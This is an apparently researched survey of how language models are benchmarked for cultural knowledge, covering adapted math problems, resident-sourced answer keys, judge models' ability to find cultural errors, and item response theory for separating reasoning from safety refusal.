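Singh and colleagues suggest reporting scores on culturally sensitive and culturally neutral questions separately. If a model does well on the neutral questions in Yoruba but badly on the sensitive ones, it can evidently handle the language and more likely lacks knowledge. The comparison is rough, though, because over half of the sensitive questions come from the humanities and almost none from the sciences. Models scored higher on the sensitive questions in the full set, probably because the humanities questions were easier for them. They scored lower on the sensitive questions in Global-MMLU Lite, a smaller version with 200 questions of each kind per language.

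The effect on rankings is also hard to judge. On average across languages, the ranking of 14 models on the sensitive questions differed from their ranking on the whole sample by 5.7 changes of rank, compared with 3.4 for the neutral questions. But the neutral questions make up 72% of the sample, so their ranking was bound to resemble the overall one more closely.

### Changing only the setting of a mathematics problem

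A cleaner test is to keep the arithmetic and change the setting. *Lost in Cultural Translation* (Karim, Karim and colleagues, 2025) replaced the names, foods, places and similar details in 1,198 GSM8K problems with ones from Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, the Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. The problems stayed in English, with the same numbers. Fourteen models attempted each problem three times and got credit only if all three answers were right. Accuracy fell by between 0.3 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 5.9 points for the small Llama 3.1 8B.

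A model that solved the original problem can evidently do the arithmetic, so its errors on the new version should show what else it lacks. Some errors suggest missing knowledge. For example, models made mistakes when the researchers replaced "wife" with *jija*, a word for an elder sister's husband. They also sometimes treated 0.1 Haitian gourdes as 1 gourde, though they handled 0.1 dollars correctly.

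Errors about family relationships and currency made up only 8.5% of the 18,887 failures that Karim and colleagues classified. Most of the rest were ordinary mistakes in reasoning or calculation. The 8.5% figure probably understates the effect of missing knowledge, because the total includes problems that models would have failed in any setting. For example, if a model fails 10% of the original problems and 13% of the adapted versions, fewer than a quarter of its failures on the adapted versions are due to the change.

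Some of the drop may come from poor adaptation. One American problem is about selling boxes of chocolate bars door to door. In the Pakistani version, two women sell boxes of *sai bhaji*, a dish of spinach and lentils, and the question is how many *sai bhaji* are in a box. A Pakistani reader would find this at least as odd as the original.

Tomar, Sahoo and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematics Isn't Culture-Free*, did a similar experiment with versions for Africa, India, China, Korea and Japan. Llama 3.1 8B lost 13 points on the African version, more than twice its largest loss in the other study, while Gemma 3 27B did slightly better on the Chinese version than on the original. GPT-4o-mini chose the new details, and three Indian computer science students checked them. The students may not have noticed details that would sound wrong in Nairobi or Seoul.

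In one example, Jim watches television for two hours and reads for half as long, three times a week, and the question is how much time this takes in four weeks. Mixtral, an open-weight model, correctly answered 36 hours. When Jim became Rohan, the model left out the three times a week. Solving Rohan's problem requires no knowledge of India, so missing knowledge can't explain the error. The cause could be fragile reasoning or bad luck on one attempt.

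Models can make mistakes when they localise the problems. Suchdev and Lovato asked three models from 2025 to translate 60 GSM8K problems into seven languages and adapt them for local pupils. The models readily changed names and currencies but left "third-graders" unchanged. For Urdu and Sindhi, an Easter egg hunt became an egg-searching competition at Eid, which is not an Eid tradition. For Bengali-speaking pupils in India, 76% of currency mentions were in taka, the currency of Bangladesh.

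### Asking the people who live there

BLEnD, a benchmark of everyday knowledge by Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), takes its answers from residents. People from 16 countries and regions helped write 500 questions, such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. About five people from each place then answered all the questions for their own area, giving up to three answers per question. Other residents removed answers that made no sense and grouped different wordings of the same answer.

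In the short-answer version, a model gets credit for any answer the residents gave. The multiple-choice version accepts only the most popular answer, and its wrong options are answers from other places. The two versions can therefore mark the same response differently.

BLEnD includes the same questions in English and the local language, so it can partly separate missing knowledge from weak language skills, though it doesn't test reasoning separately. Averaged over 16 models of the time, short-answer scores ranged from 79% for the United States to 12% for Ethiopia when the questions were in Amharic. Models did better on the Ethiopian questions in English, so some of their trouble was with Amharic.

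Uzor and colleagues object that BLEnD includes questions about the main Thanksgiving dish in Northern Nigeria and how people there celebrate Halloween, although communities there observe neither holiday. BLEnD's annotators could mark a question "not applicable to our culture", and Myung and colleagues dropped a question from the multiple-choice version if it was marked this way in even one country. But the objection holds for the short-answer version. The weakness comes from using the same questions everywhere, which makes places comparable but means that some of the 500 questions for Northern Nigeria are about holidays that communities there don't celebrate.

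CulturalBench avoids this by having people write questions about their own culture. An AI assistant turned each idea into a multiple-choice question, which the writer could revise to make it harder for a model. Five people from the relevant country or region checked every draft and could tick more than one option. Chiu and colleagues kept a question only if at least four of the five agreed on an answer, which cut more than 3,000 drafts to 1,696 questions covering 45 countries and regions.

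A model can get the right answer without understanding the question. A simple program that never saw the question, and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name (chopsticks for China, for example), scored 40%, compared with 25% for guessing. In the harder version of the test, the model has to judge each of the four options as true or false and gets credit only if all four are right. The best model of the time, OpenAI's o1, scored about 90% on the easy version and 61% on the hard one, while people scored 92%.

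Models had the most difficulty with questions that have several correct answers. For example, most people in China use chopsticks every day, but they also use spoons. Models averaged 21% on the 142 questions of this kind, compared with 50% on questions with a single answer. The gap for people was only 6 points. Models tended to choose the stereotypical answer and mark the others as wrong.

### Giving the model the rule

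Of these designs, NormAd comes closest to separating reasoning from knowledge. Its 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries don't name the country, so the same story could have a different answer in another country. GPT-4 wrote the stories from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian reference work on customs. With one of three kinds of help, the model being tested has to decide whether a character's behaviour was acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

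| What the model gets | GPT-4 | Mistral 7B | People |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The rule, such as "leave a little food on your plate" | 87.6% | 81.8% | 95.6% |
| The country and a general value, such as respect for the host's effort | 59–63% | 59–63% | 91.6% |
| The country only | 51–56% | 51–56% | not tested |

When a model fails despite being given the rule, missing knowledge can't explain the failure. If it succeeds with the rule but fails when given only the country, it probably didn't know the norm or failed to recall it. Both models' accuracy was at least 25 percentage points lower with only the country than with the rule, so missing knowledge seems to have been the larger problem. The human figures are less precise, since the 91.6% comes from students in three countries judging only 36 stories.

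The models still made reasoning errors. When the rule was irrelevant to the story, the five best models averaged 42%, compared with 98% for people. In one such story, Alex shares his lunch with a friend who arrives unexpectedly, and the rule is that guests may compliment food they don't like. The expected answer is "neutral", which is partly a convention of the test, because most people would call sharing lunch acceptable if they hadn't been told to consider only the rule.

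The same method would work for other benchmarks. A tester could add the necessary local fact to each prompt and run the test again. The gain would be a fair estimate of how much missing knowledge had lowered the model's score.

### IndQA

OpenAI released IndQA, a benchmark for India, in November 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025), 261 Indian experts helped create its 2,278 questions in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English that many people use in conversation. The questions cover ten areas, from food and religion to law and architecture. The experts, who included a Telugu screenwriter and a chess grandmaster, wrote the questions directly in each language instead of translating them.

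An expert drafted a difficult question that required reasoning about their region and speciality. OpenAI then tried it on GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5, and kept it only if most of these models failed to give an acceptable answer. The expert also wrote an ideal answer, an English translation so that others could check the question, and a rubric that gave each criterion points according to its importance. Other experts reviewed the result, and the writer revised it until they approved. During a test, a judge model marks each response against the rubric, and the score is the share of the available points earned.

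An invented example is a question in Hindi about what a foreign visitor should wear and bring to the funeral of a Hindu colleague's father.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends plain white or pale clothes | 5 | yes |
| Explains that white is the traditional colour of mourning | 4 | yes |
| Says that customs vary and suggests asking the family | 3 | no |
| Avoids recommending sweets or a festive gift | 3 | yes |

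The response earns 12 of 15 points, or 80%. An expert who thought the most important advice was to ask the family might give that criterion 8 points, and the same response would then score 12 of 20, or 60%. The weights are part of the answer key, and two people from the same culture could reasonably set them differently.

Adversarial filtering makes this problem worse. It tends to keep questions with wrong keys, and for the same reason it will keep questions on which the expert holds an unusual view. Peer review should catch some of these, but OpenAI doesn't say how often the reviewers disagreed.

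OpenAI warns against comparing scores across languages. The questions differ, so a higher score in Tamil than in Odia doesn't show that a model is better at Tamil. OpenAI also warns against comparing its models with other companies', because the filter selected questions that OpenAI's models failed, which could put all of OpenAI's models at a disadvantage.

OpenAI instead plans to use IndQA to track progress within a family of models. That comparison can also mislead, because a successor that wasn't used in the filter could appear to improve without being any better. IndQA also doesn't separate reasoning from knowledge, since a model can fail the funeral question through a lack of either.

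### When people from the same place disagree

In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question got an average of only 3.16 out of 5 votes. Some of this disagreement comes from mistakes, but much of it probably reflects differences in how people live. There are at least three ways to turn such answers into an answer key.

Suppose 100 residents of a town say what they usually eat for breakfast on a workday: 50 say porridge, 35 flatbread and 15 eggs. A *majority key* accepts only the most popular answer. Another option is to accept every answer a resident gave. A *distribution key* compares how often the model gives each answer with how often residents do. One simple way to score this is to add up the smaller of the two shares for each answer. The table shows how four models would score if each answered the question many times.

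| Model's answers | Majority key | Several accepted answers | Distribution key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always porridge | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Always flatbread | 0% | 100% | 35% |
| 50% porridge, 35% flatbread, 15% eggs | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Always cornflakes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first model beats the third under the majority key but loses to it under the distribution key. If we accept several answers, we can't tell the first three models apart.

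The best key depends on what the model is for. A visitor who asks what to serve local guests needs one sensible suggestion, so an answer such as flatbread deserves full marks. Someone using a model to predict a survey needs the right proportions. A majority key makes sense when nearly everyone agrees, but otherwise it penalises a model for describing a large minority correctly. A distribution key would be a mistake for plain facts, because it would reward a model for getting dates wrong as often as the public does.

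The distribution key also needs far more people than most benchmarks ask. With five residents, the 95% margin of error on an answer that half the population would give is about ±44 percentage points, compared with ±10 for a hundred. A strict majority rule is also unreliable with small samples. If 70% of a population would tick an answer, there is only a 53% chance that at least four out of five randomly chosen people will tick it. CulturalBench requires that much agreement, which makes its keys dependable but excludes many of the questions on which people differ.

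Newer benchmarks handle disagreement in various ways. For *BanglaSocialBench* (2026), on social interaction in Bangladesh, two lead annotators discussed each disputed question and settled on one answer. This works well if somebody made a mistake, but not if both sides were right. *ScopeBench* (2026) also publishes how the annotators voted, and flags the 85 norms on which they split two to one. These make up only 2.56% of the set, but the makers had already removed norms with too little agreement.

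The key can also grow after a benchmark's release. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), markers from the community give full credit to a valid answer that isn't in the key. To keep this policy from accepting every answer, testers could borrow a rule from *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), whose quality checks accept a view outside the mainstream if an identifiable group holds it.

### Is culture a list of facts?

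Some researchers think better keys won't fix the main problem. *Culture is Not Trivia* (2025) argues that culture is something people do together, not a collection of facts about them, and that a model trained on what people say about cultures mostly learns stereotypes. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Hire Your Anthropologist!*, after a close reading of 20 benchmarks. They say many of the benchmarks treat a country as a single culture, use a few annotators to represent everyone in it, and treat disagreement as noise. Anthropologists see disagreement as a normal part of culture, so the team wants benchmarks to record disputes and keep more than one "ground truth".

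BLEnD's results give this some support. Reviewers classed 48% of GPT-4's wrong answers about Ethiopia as stereotypical. For West Java, the model often answered questions about food with *seblak*, a famous local dish, regardless of the occasion in the question.

Lists of facts are still useful, because a model that gets only 12% of everyday questions about Ethiopia right will probably serve Ethiopians badly. The objection to them is stronger when a model scores well, since it may know the facts without being able to use them. *CURE* (2025) classes NormAd as "thin" evaluation with context because the model reads a story but only has to pick a verdict. It recommends also asking the model to explain its reasoning.

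Michael's dinner shows why the verdict alone may not be enough. An Egyptian host might mind an empty plate at a formal meal but not when an old friend drops in. The story describes Tom as a friend but doesn't specify how close the two men are, and NormAd's key has one answer for the whole country. A model that responded with a question about how well they know each other would get no credit.

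## Can a model mark answers that depend on culture?

If NormAd required models to explain their verdicts on Michael's empty plate, testers couldn't mark the explanations by exact match. Paying Egyptians to read thousands of them is expensive, so testers often use a judge model for such answers. The judge model then has to detect what an Egyptian reader would notice.

### Thin and thick errors

*JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of how well judge models find cultural errors, gives the example of a story set in Indonesia that mentions jasmine as one of a city's pleasant smells. The grammar and facts are correct, but an Indonesian reader is likely to think of funerals. In a similar case, a model called the scent "typically a harbinger of peace". Annotators objected that Indonesians, especially on Java, tend to take a sudden strong smell of jasmine as a sign that a spirit is near.

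A *thin* error is a factual mistake that anyone could catch by looking it up. A *thick cultural error* is a wrong connotation, poor fit, lack of specificity or missing context that a local reader notices even though the facts are right. The terms come from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and the anthropologist Clifford Geertz borrowed them, using "thick description" for an account of what an action means to the people involved. Rida Qadri and colleagues applied the idea to AI in 2025, and *JuICE* adapts their categories.

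| Category | Type | Example from a model's response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inaccuracy | thin | An undergraduate degree in environmental science at an Indonesian university that has no such degree |
| Incoherence | thick | Making traditional snacks at an educational garden where all the other activities are farming |
| Specificity | thick | Treating "religious activities" and Islamic study as the same thing, in a country with six official religions |
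| Connotation | thick | Jasmine as a sign of peace |
| Missing context | thick | A football fan in a Seoul sports bar gripping a soda during a big match, when most people would have a beer |

Language errors divide in the same way. A spelling mistake is thin, while the wrong tone is thick.

The boundary is not always clear. One response left Catholicism and Confucianism out of a list of Indonesia's religions. The team classed this as missing context and therefore thick, even though the country's six official religions are easy to look up.

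### How people marked the responses

*JuICE* is a paper from Google, KAIST in South Korea and Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia. It collects responses from three 2025 models to everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and practical advice set in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. The models answered in English and, for the last three countries, also in the main local language. There were 150 responses for each of the seven combinations of country and language, or 1,050 in total. Another model corrected the grammar of the responses first, so that annotators wouldn't spend most of their attention on simple slips.

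The annotators were 44 native speakers who had each spent at least half their life in the country. In the first stage, two of them independently read each response, highlighted anything that seemed culturally or linguistically wrong, and explained why. Two judge models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. In the second stage, people checked all the highlights. The second annotator checked the first's, and both checked the models'. A highlight stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed it was an error. This left 7,470 errors, about seven per response, and 40.5% of them were thick.

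Thick errors made up 46.5% of the errors that people found, compared with 39.1% for Gemini and 24.0% for GPT. But the models highlighted more errors per response, averaging 4.9 and 3.3 respectively, compared with 2.3 for people. The finished answer key therefore contains many errors that we already know a model can find, which makes the test easier for judges than one that uses a key written by people alone.

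### Precision, recall and F1

The team then had ten other judge models look for the errors. A judge's highlight matches one in the key if the two share more than a fifth of all the words they cover between them. If the key has "scent of jasmine" and the judge highlights "The scent of jasmine, typically a harbinger of peace", they share three words out of nine, which is enough. If the judge highlights a 20-word sentence containing the same three words, it gets no credit.

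Three numbers summarise the result:

- Precision is the share of the judge's highlights that match an error in the key.
- Recall is the share of the errors in the key that the judge finds.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. A judge that highlighted every phrase would find every error, but its precision would be very low.

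Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a precision of 0.465 and a recall of 0.554, which give an F1 of 0.51. It missed 45% of the errors, and more than half of its highlights matched nothing in the key.

Accuracy alone would not have shown this. In a second test, judges said whether a sentence contained an error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 85% of the time but found just 24% of the faulty sentences. The published figures imply that about 18% of the sentences had an error, so a judge that marked every sentence as correct would be right about 82% of the time.

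The measured precision of the judges is probably too low. When annotators checked Gemini 3 Pro's highlights while building the dataset, they agreed with 84% to 91% of them, depending on the country and language, and its successor is unlikely to be so much worse. Many of the successor's unmatched highlights may be real errors that nobody had marked, since *JuICE* doesn't claim to have found every error. But people may accept a doubtful error too easily when it comes with a fluent explanation, so the true precision is probably between the measured figure and the annotators' rate of agreement.

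Recall on the errors that people found is more informative, because no judge model helped to choose those errors. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, found 48% of these errors, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 46%.

Recall also varied a lot with the kind of error. The table gives the range for the six best judges.

| Kind of error | Type | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain language mistake | thin | 0.36–0.72 |
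| Cultural inaccuracy | thin | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation | thick | 0.25–0.55 |
| Specificity | thick | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing context | thick | 0.19–0.31 |

Missing context is presumably hardest to detect because there are no wrong words to flag, so a judge has to know what a local writer would have added. But thick errors are only part of the problem. Averaged over 14 models, including some weaker ones, recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones.

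The judges did worst on the American responses, with an average F1 of 0.21, and best on the Bengali ones, with 0.42. About 70% of the errors that people found in the American responses were thick, while most of those in the Bengali responses were just language mistakes, so the scores don't mean that the judges know Bangladesh better than the United States. Models built for Korean, Indonesian or other Southeast Asian languages did no better than the strongest general models, even in those languages.

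Automated fact-checking did not reliably find the errors that annotators marked. The team had a program extract cultural claims from the responses and look for support on Wikipedia or through Google Search, treating any unsupported claim as an error. The F1 was 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google. In 2,122 sentences, the search found support for a claim in a passage that annotators had marked as wrong. For example, one response correctly defined the Korean concept of *han* as collective grief and sorrow, then used it as if it meant specifically mourning the dead.

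Telling the judge what to look for helps somewhat. The team gave Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model, definitions and examples of each error category. Its recall rose from 34.0% to 38.5%, with a larger gain for thick errors (6.8 points) than for thin ones (4.5). But precision fell from 59.8% to 52.1%, so F1 rose by only 0.01, less than the typical variation between prompt wordings. Giving the judge examples of only thin errors made it worse at finding four of the five kinds of thick error. Similar help raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall of thick cultural errors by about 12 points, but its F1 fell slightly. Guidance seems mostly to make a judge flag more possible errors, which is much more useful if a person will check them.

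### Marking explanations in Igbo

Uzor and colleagues tested marking in a language with far less text online. Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, published in October 2026, has 296 questions about Igbo culture in both English and Igbo. Each question has a multiple-choice version and an open version, which the model answers in two to four sentences. The wrong options are typical misunderstandings, such as a Western assumption or a custom of the Yoruba or Hausa, two other large Nigerian peoples.

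Llama 3.3 70B got 99.0% of the multiple-choice questions right in English and 46.1% in Igbo. With the instructions in English and only the question in Igbo, it still got 91.6%. Most of the drop came when the instructions were in Igbo too, so the model may have had more trouble following the instructions than answering the questions. Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only about a point.

The high English scores don't show much understanding of the culture either. In a question about a proverb on sharing resources with the extended family before the nuclear family, one wrong option is that resources "must be strictly divided into equal individual portions" for the sake of absolute egalitarianism. A model could reject that option from its tone alone. The team also had a person mark open answers to 59 of the questions. On these, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct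 explanation only 2.3% of the time. For Gemini, the figures were 97.2% and 26.0%.

Gemini 2.0 Flash then judged the other seven models' open answers. A native-speaking linguist marked the same 1,238 answers, giving 0 to 2 points for each of four qualities.

| Quality | Human's average | Judge's average | Weighted kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Cultural richness | 0.05 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
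| Fit to the situation | 0.77 | 1.56 | 0.26 |
| Language quality | 1.49 | 1.58 | 0.83 |

The judge gave higher marks than the human on every dimension, but the two were close on language quality. We would expect this from a marker who reads Igbo fairly well but doesn't know the customs. Gemini's own explanations were mostly wrong, so it would often have been unable to tell whether another model's were right.

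The size of the gap is uncertain, though, because only one person, a linguist, marked the answers. The table would look the same whether the linguist was too strict or the judge too lenient. The linguist also gave every answer the same mark for accuracy as for richness, so the two rows are effectively one measurement. Uzor and colleagues argue that an inaccurate answer can't be culturally rich, but this doesn't explain why no accurate answer lacked detail. They plan to have two people mark 100 to 200 answers, which would help to separate the judge's errors from one person's habits.

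The models are also old by late 2026 standards, and a current judge might do better. The multiple-choice scores for one of them, GPT-OSS 20B, are misleading because its reasoning counted towards a 300-token limit, and it often reached the limit before giving an answer. About 60% of its multiple-choice responses were blank and counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 97.0% of the time. The team reran the blank items for the larger version of the model with a limit of 4,000 tokens and got a valid answer to every one, but couldn't do the same for the 20B version because the provider no longer offered it.

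### The case for judge models

The best results for model judges come from *CURE*, which asks models to explain their verdicts on social situations and uses GPT-5 to mark the explanations. Three trained annotators also marked 400 of the explanations, and their ratings correlated with GPT-5's at 0.72 to 0.81. On whether the overall answer was right, GPT-5's agreement with people (a kappa of 0.79) was almost as high as people's agreement with each other (0.82).

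However, GPT-5 had a much easier task than the judges in *JuICE*, because its prompt included the relevant norm or symbol. For Michael's dinner, it would see the rule about leaving a little food and only have to check whether the explanation contained it. Three people also can't be locals in every country that *CURE* covers, since NormAd alone includes 75. The correlations show that GPT-5 applies a written rule much as trained people do, but not that either would notice a problem the rule leaves out.

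Ratings of whole answers can also agree closely even if the judge misses an entire kind of error. For example, a person and a judge might both start at 10 and take off a point for every error they find, but the judge can't detect thick errors.

| Response | Thin errors | Thick errors | Person's rating | Judge's rating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
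| D | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The correlation between the ratings is 0.99, although the judge missed all nine thick errors. The correlation is high because careless responses tend to have more errors of both kinds, so counting one kind is enough to rank the responses. Correlation also ignores a constant difference between two raters' marks. In CAB-Igbo, the judge and the linguist ranked the answers very similarly for fit to the situation (a rank correlation of 0.88), but gave the same mark only 22% of the time.

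So a high correlation supports using the judge to rank responses of mixed quality, but only weakly supports using it to tell an Indonesian publisher that a story has no cultural errors, or to compare two models whose remaining errors are mostly thick.

Inflated marks also appear in *DIWALI* (Sahoo, Brahma and Desarkar, 2025), which had seven small models adapt American texts, including GSM8K problems, for Indian readers. In one problem, two people compete to eat the most fruit roll-ups, a flat sweet that comes in a roll. A model replaced these with laddoos, which are round, and kept the rest, so that one contestant's was "two laddoos wide and 24 laddoos long". Two judge models and five people from different parts of India rated how well the adapted problems suited India, from 0 to 5.

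Both judges gave an average rating of 3.2, compared with 2.1 from the people. One judge, Mistral 7B, also hardly distinguished between the seven models, giving them averages between 3.17 and 3.35, while the people's averages ranged from 0.75 to 2.68. Both judges are small models that few testers would choose today, so this is better evidence about small judges than about judges in general. The evidence is also limited because people rated only 50 problems per model.

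Some teams check their judge only against other models. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for training models on the values of particular countries. To see whether the training worked, the team had GPT-5 Mini rate responses from 1 to 7 on cultural dimensions, such as how strongly a response favours rewarding individual performance. Two stronger models rated 500 of the same responses, and agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was at least 0.92. The team used a judge prompt that an earlier team had already validated, so they didn't compare the ratings with people's.

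The agreement shows that the ratings don't depend much on which of these models gives them. But models learn from much of the same text, so they could all be wrong about Zimbabwe in the same way. A prompt that works well with one judge may work less well with another.

Agarwal and colleagues did ask people about the trained models. Evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan saw pairs of responses and picked the one more typical of their country's values. They chose the trained model over the original 66% of the time, though the figure for Brazil, 58%, wasn't statistically significant. This gives the judge some indirect support. However, the team used the 36 prompts on which the judge's scores for the two models differed most, so we learn little from the test about how reliable the judge is when the difference is small.

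### Disagreement among people

People also disagree about culture, so a model judge that disagrees with them might be no worse than another person. *JuICE* seems to support this. When two people sorted errors into the categories, the kappa between them was only 0.59, compared with 0.56 between a model and people.

But these figures measure agreement about the type of error, not about whether there is one. Two Indonesians can agree that the jasmine is wrong but disagree about whether the problem is connotation or incoherence. A better measure is how often the second annotator upheld an error that the first had found, which ranged from 64% for the American responses to 87% for the Bengali ones. So people also disagreed about whether something was an error, most often where thick errors were most common. The team dropped the errors that the second annotator rejected, so any error a judge misses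 is one that two local readers agreed on.

A stronger defence of the judges is that confirming an error someone else has highlighted is easier than finding it. *JuICE* doesn't report how many of one annotator's errors the other found unaided. If that figure were 50%, the best judge's 48% would look respectable. The same two annotators read every response independently, so the team could probably calculate this from its data.

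In the Indian study, the five human raters disagreed a lot. For one of the seven models, the average kappa between pairs of raters was only 0.21. Yet for every model, all five people gave a lower average score than either judge did. If the judges had differed from people only as much as people differ from each other, some of the judges' averages should have fallen among the people's. Because the judges' averages were always higher, the judges were biased, however much the people disagreed with each other.

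Disagreement among raters is noise if it comes from slips, tiredness or different readings of the scale. This kind should shrink when raters discuss the case or mark it again, and averaging several marks removes most of it. If the disagreement follows region, religion or age and remains after each side has heard the other's reasons, it is a real difference between groups. Suppose most Javanese readers object to the jasmine in a story and most readers from other islands don't. An average mark would match neither group's reaction, so it would be better to report both.

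Sahoo and colleagues had one rater per region, and the same rater gave five of the seven models their highest average score. That rater may have been generous, or the scores may reflect a regional difference. Distinguishing between these explanations requires several raters from each region.

*JuICE*'s rule that everyone must agree has a similar drawback. It removes careless marks, but also errors that only part of the population would notice. The annotators were already a narrow group, since eight of the ten Koreans were under 25 and all but one of the 14 Bangladeshis were men.

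### Ways to improve the marking

Local raters are the obvious alternative to a judge model, and all the evidence of what judges miss comes from them. They needn't be expensive, since Agarwal and colleagues paid evaluators $8 an hour. At that rate, having two people mark each of 1,050 responses would take 350 hours and cost $2,800, if each person needed ten minutes per response. Finding raters is the harder problem, and the same team couldn't recruit enough people in Malaysia or Zimbabwe through Prolific, a site where researchers hire participants. Raters also have to mark a new set of open answers for every new model, whereas an answer key for multiple-choice questions can be reused.

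A local rubric, like the ones in IndQA, needs local experts only to write it. *CURE* is indirect evidence that such rubrics work, because its judge had the relevant rule and did well. A rubric should help most with missing context, where judges were weakest, because an item such as "names all six official religions" lets a judge check for what is missing. It can't help with an error that its writer didn't foresee. For example, a rubric for a story about city life is unlikely to include a line about jasmine.

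Using a panel of judges requires only more computing. *CURE* reduced the variance of one of its ratings by 28% by combining several gradings. How much a panel helps depends on whether its members miss the same errors. If three judges each find 40% of the errors independently, together they will find 1 − 0.6³, or 78%, but if they all find the same errors, the total stays at 40%. The close agreement between models in *PLURAL* suggests that their mistakes may overlap heavily. Averaging the two judges' marks in the Indian study wouldn't have corrected them, because both judges' marks were too high.

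Testers can also let a judge mark the easy cases and send the doubtful ones to people. *CURE*'s judge disagreed strongly with people on 78 of the 400 responses. If testers could pick out such cases in advance, they could avoid about four fifths of the human marking. Of these cases, 38% involved fine distinctions between subgroups and 32% involved conflicting norms. Both are partly predictable from the question, so testers could send all questions of those kinds to people. But *CURE* identified the 78 cases by having people mark all 400 responses, and nobody has shown that a judge's uncertainty would pick out the same ones. A judge that lacks the relevant cultural knowledge, such as the link between jasmine and funerals, may mark an answer wrongly without showing any uncertainty.

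People therefore also need to read some of the responses that the judge passed. Suppose a judge passes 9,000 responses, and two local readers check a random 300 of them without seeing the judge's marks. At the same pay and speed as before, this costs $800. If both readers find the same serious error in 60 of the 300, the judge has probably missed serious errors in 20% of the responses it passed (plus or minus 4.5 percentage points), or roughly 1,400 to 2,200 responses. The tester would need a separate sample for each country and each model. As models improve, they may make fewer thin errors but still make thick ones, and a judge that mostly detects thin errors would then overrate the best models most.

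## Do reasoning benchmarks and safety benchmarks measure different things?

If models that reason better also do better on safety tests, a rising safety score may reflect better reasoning and little else. To separate the two, researchers compare many models' results on each question and look for groups of questions on which the same models tend to do well.

Suppose four models each get two arithmetic problems and two requests for help with a crime. A score of 1 means the model solved the problem or refused the request.

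| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Phishing email | Malware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model's result on one arithmetic problem predicts its result on the other, but doesn't predict whether it refuses a request. It takes at least two abilities to explain this pattern. Real results are messier because questions also differ in difficulty. A model may pass an easy arithmetic problem and fail a hard one even though both require the same ability.

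### Item response theory

Psychologists developed item response theory to deal with this. Its most common version gives the probability of a correct answer as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the model's ability and *b* is the question's difficulty. When they are equal, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The discrimination, *a*, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes *b*. NIST's mixed model, in its simplest form, is the special case where *a* is 1 for every question. Ability has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its average to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

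If a question has a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, then *a*(θ − *b*) is −1 for a model with an ability of 0.5, so its chance of answering correctly is 1/(1 + *e*), or 27%. A model with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance. If the discrimination were only 0.5, the chances would be 44% and 62%, and the question would distinguish the models much less.

Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so a program searches for the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed answers most probable. A right answer counts for more in the ability estimate when the question has high discrimination. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI evaluations assume about capability, warns that two models with the same accuracy can therefore get different ability estimates.

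With two abilities, the formula becomes

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a*₁θ₁ + *a*₂θ₂ − *d*)))

where *d* is the question's overall difficulty. Let θ₁ be reasoning and θ₂ the tendency to refuse harmful requests. The bakery problem would have a large *a*₁ and an *a*₂ near zero, and a plain request for a phishing email the reverse. Now take a question that depends equally on both, with *a*₁, *a*₂ and *d* all equal to 1. A model with abilities (2, 0) has a 73% chance, and so does a model with abilities (0, 2).

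This formula lets a strength in one ability make up for a weakness in the other. That suits tasks such as recognising a person by face or by voice, an example given in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), but it works badly for tasks that need both abilities. If a model can't work out that a coded message asks for a bomb recipe, its willingness to refuse such requests is of little use.

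### Model size as a hidden factor

A method based on what benchmark scores have in common may just measure model size, because larger language models tend to do better at almost everything. Kearns (2025) examined this problem in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford.

The latent factor model, psychologists' usual tool, treats each benchmark score as a weighted sum of a few hidden factors plus an error specific to that benchmark. Its inputs don't include the sizes of the language models. Since size affects nearly every score, the factor that best explains the scores tends to be a stand-in for size.

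Computer scientists use scaling laws to predict benchmark scores from a model's size or training compute. One newer kind first reduces many benchmark scores to a few capability numbers, then uses those to predict performance on other tasks. The reduction usually relies on principal component analysis, which has no term for measurement error. If one benchmark's instructions confuse some models, the lost points are therefore counted as a difference in capability.

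Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two approaches:

capabilities = *w* log *n* + residual

adjusted scores = *L* × capabilities + error

Here *n* is the number of parameters in the model, *w* is how strongly size raises each capability, and *L* is how much each benchmark depends on each capability. The adjustment allows for lucky guesses and for the S-shaped curve in the item response formula. Size affects capabilities but doesn't fully determine them, and the error term can account for quirks of a single benchmark.

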